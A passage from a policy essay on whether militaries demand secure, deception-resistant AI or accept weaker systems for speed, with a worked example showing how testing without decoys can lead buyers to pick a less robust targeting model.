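One reading of this record is that fear of attack makes buyers more demanding. Sections 1512 and 1513 and the Banks–Gillibrand bill support this reading. The people who write specifications also show signs of it. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the US Army, through Project Griffin, wants AI agents to watch its networks and act against intruders automatically. Before the agents existed, an Army official asked vendors to help make them secure, warning that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed".

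The other reading is that militaries knowingly accept weak AI because they are in a hurry. The best evidence for this is the suspension of outside certification and the cuts to the test office. In June 2026 a presidential memo also pushed the national-security agencies to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). The PLA's short schedules are weaker evidence for the same reading.

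The two readings partly describe different people. Legislators can demand security without having to deliver a system, while an acquisition official who misses a deadline has to explain the delay immediately. If the system fails against an enemy's decoys years later, that official may have changed jobs. The readings also apply to different attacks. American buyers have begun to demand protection against theft, tampering and intrusion, where they can borrow rules from ordinary cybersecurity. They demand much less protection against deception in the field, where no comparable rules exist.

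Fielding a model quickly can be better than hardening it first, depending on when the war comes. In a hypothetical case, a military will replace its targeting model in two years. The ordinary version is ready now and finds 80 per cent of targets, or 40 per cent when the enemy uses deception. A hardened version needs six more months and finds 75 per cent, or 70 per cent against deception. If fighting goes on throughout the two years, the hardened version finds more targets only if the enemy uses deception more than about 66 per cent of the time. If the fighting starts after both versions are ready, the delay doesn't matter and the threshold falls to about 14 per cent.

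A buyer can make this comparison only after testing both versions against deception. In a trial without decoys, the ordinary model scores 80 and the hardened one 75, so the company that hardened its model loses the contract. Weak testing can therefore lead even a buyer who wants reliability to choose the less reliable product, which is the strongest reason to worry about the test office.

It is harder to show that militaries are buying decoys and jammers in place of robust AI, though they are certainly interested in them. The PLA has asked for new ways to jam, and Probasco and colleagues urge Washington to invest in deception against Chinese sensors. A cheap decoy is easy to justify, but it only weakens the enemy's AI and does not improve the buyer's own. A military could sensibly pay for both, so only a shift of money from testing to decoys in its budget would show that it had chosen one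 over the other.
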